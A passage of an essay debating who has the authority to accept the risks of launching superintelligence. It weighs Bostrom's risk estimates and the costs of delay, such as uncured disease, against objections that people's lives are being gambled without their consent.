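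Bostrom answers that an analysis can inform a decision without settling who should make it. He also expects whatever process decides the outcome to fall short of full legitimacy, so it is useful to know what would serve people's interests. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's complaint about gambling with people's lives without asking them.

Some people argue for hurrying to build superintelligence because it might cure the sick and dying. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure, or asked the families whether they agree.

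Delay also affects people who have not agreed to it. One forum commenter compares a government that blocks medical progress to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. Another replies that failing to provide a future cure is different from causing a death. The distinction seems important, because a launch could kill people who were in no danger, whereas a delay leaves people exposed to illnesses they already faced. But it can't justify delay no matter how many people die waiting. If the AI risk were one in a million, requiring everyone's agreement would let a single person block the launch and leave millions to die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured.

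The objection is much stronger at the risk levels in Bostrom's tables. Launching a superintelligence could expose about two billion children to a 20% chance of death, although most of them could wait decades for a safer launch. An elected government might claim the authority to accept that risk for its own citizens, but hardly for the rest of the world, and a private company has no such authority.
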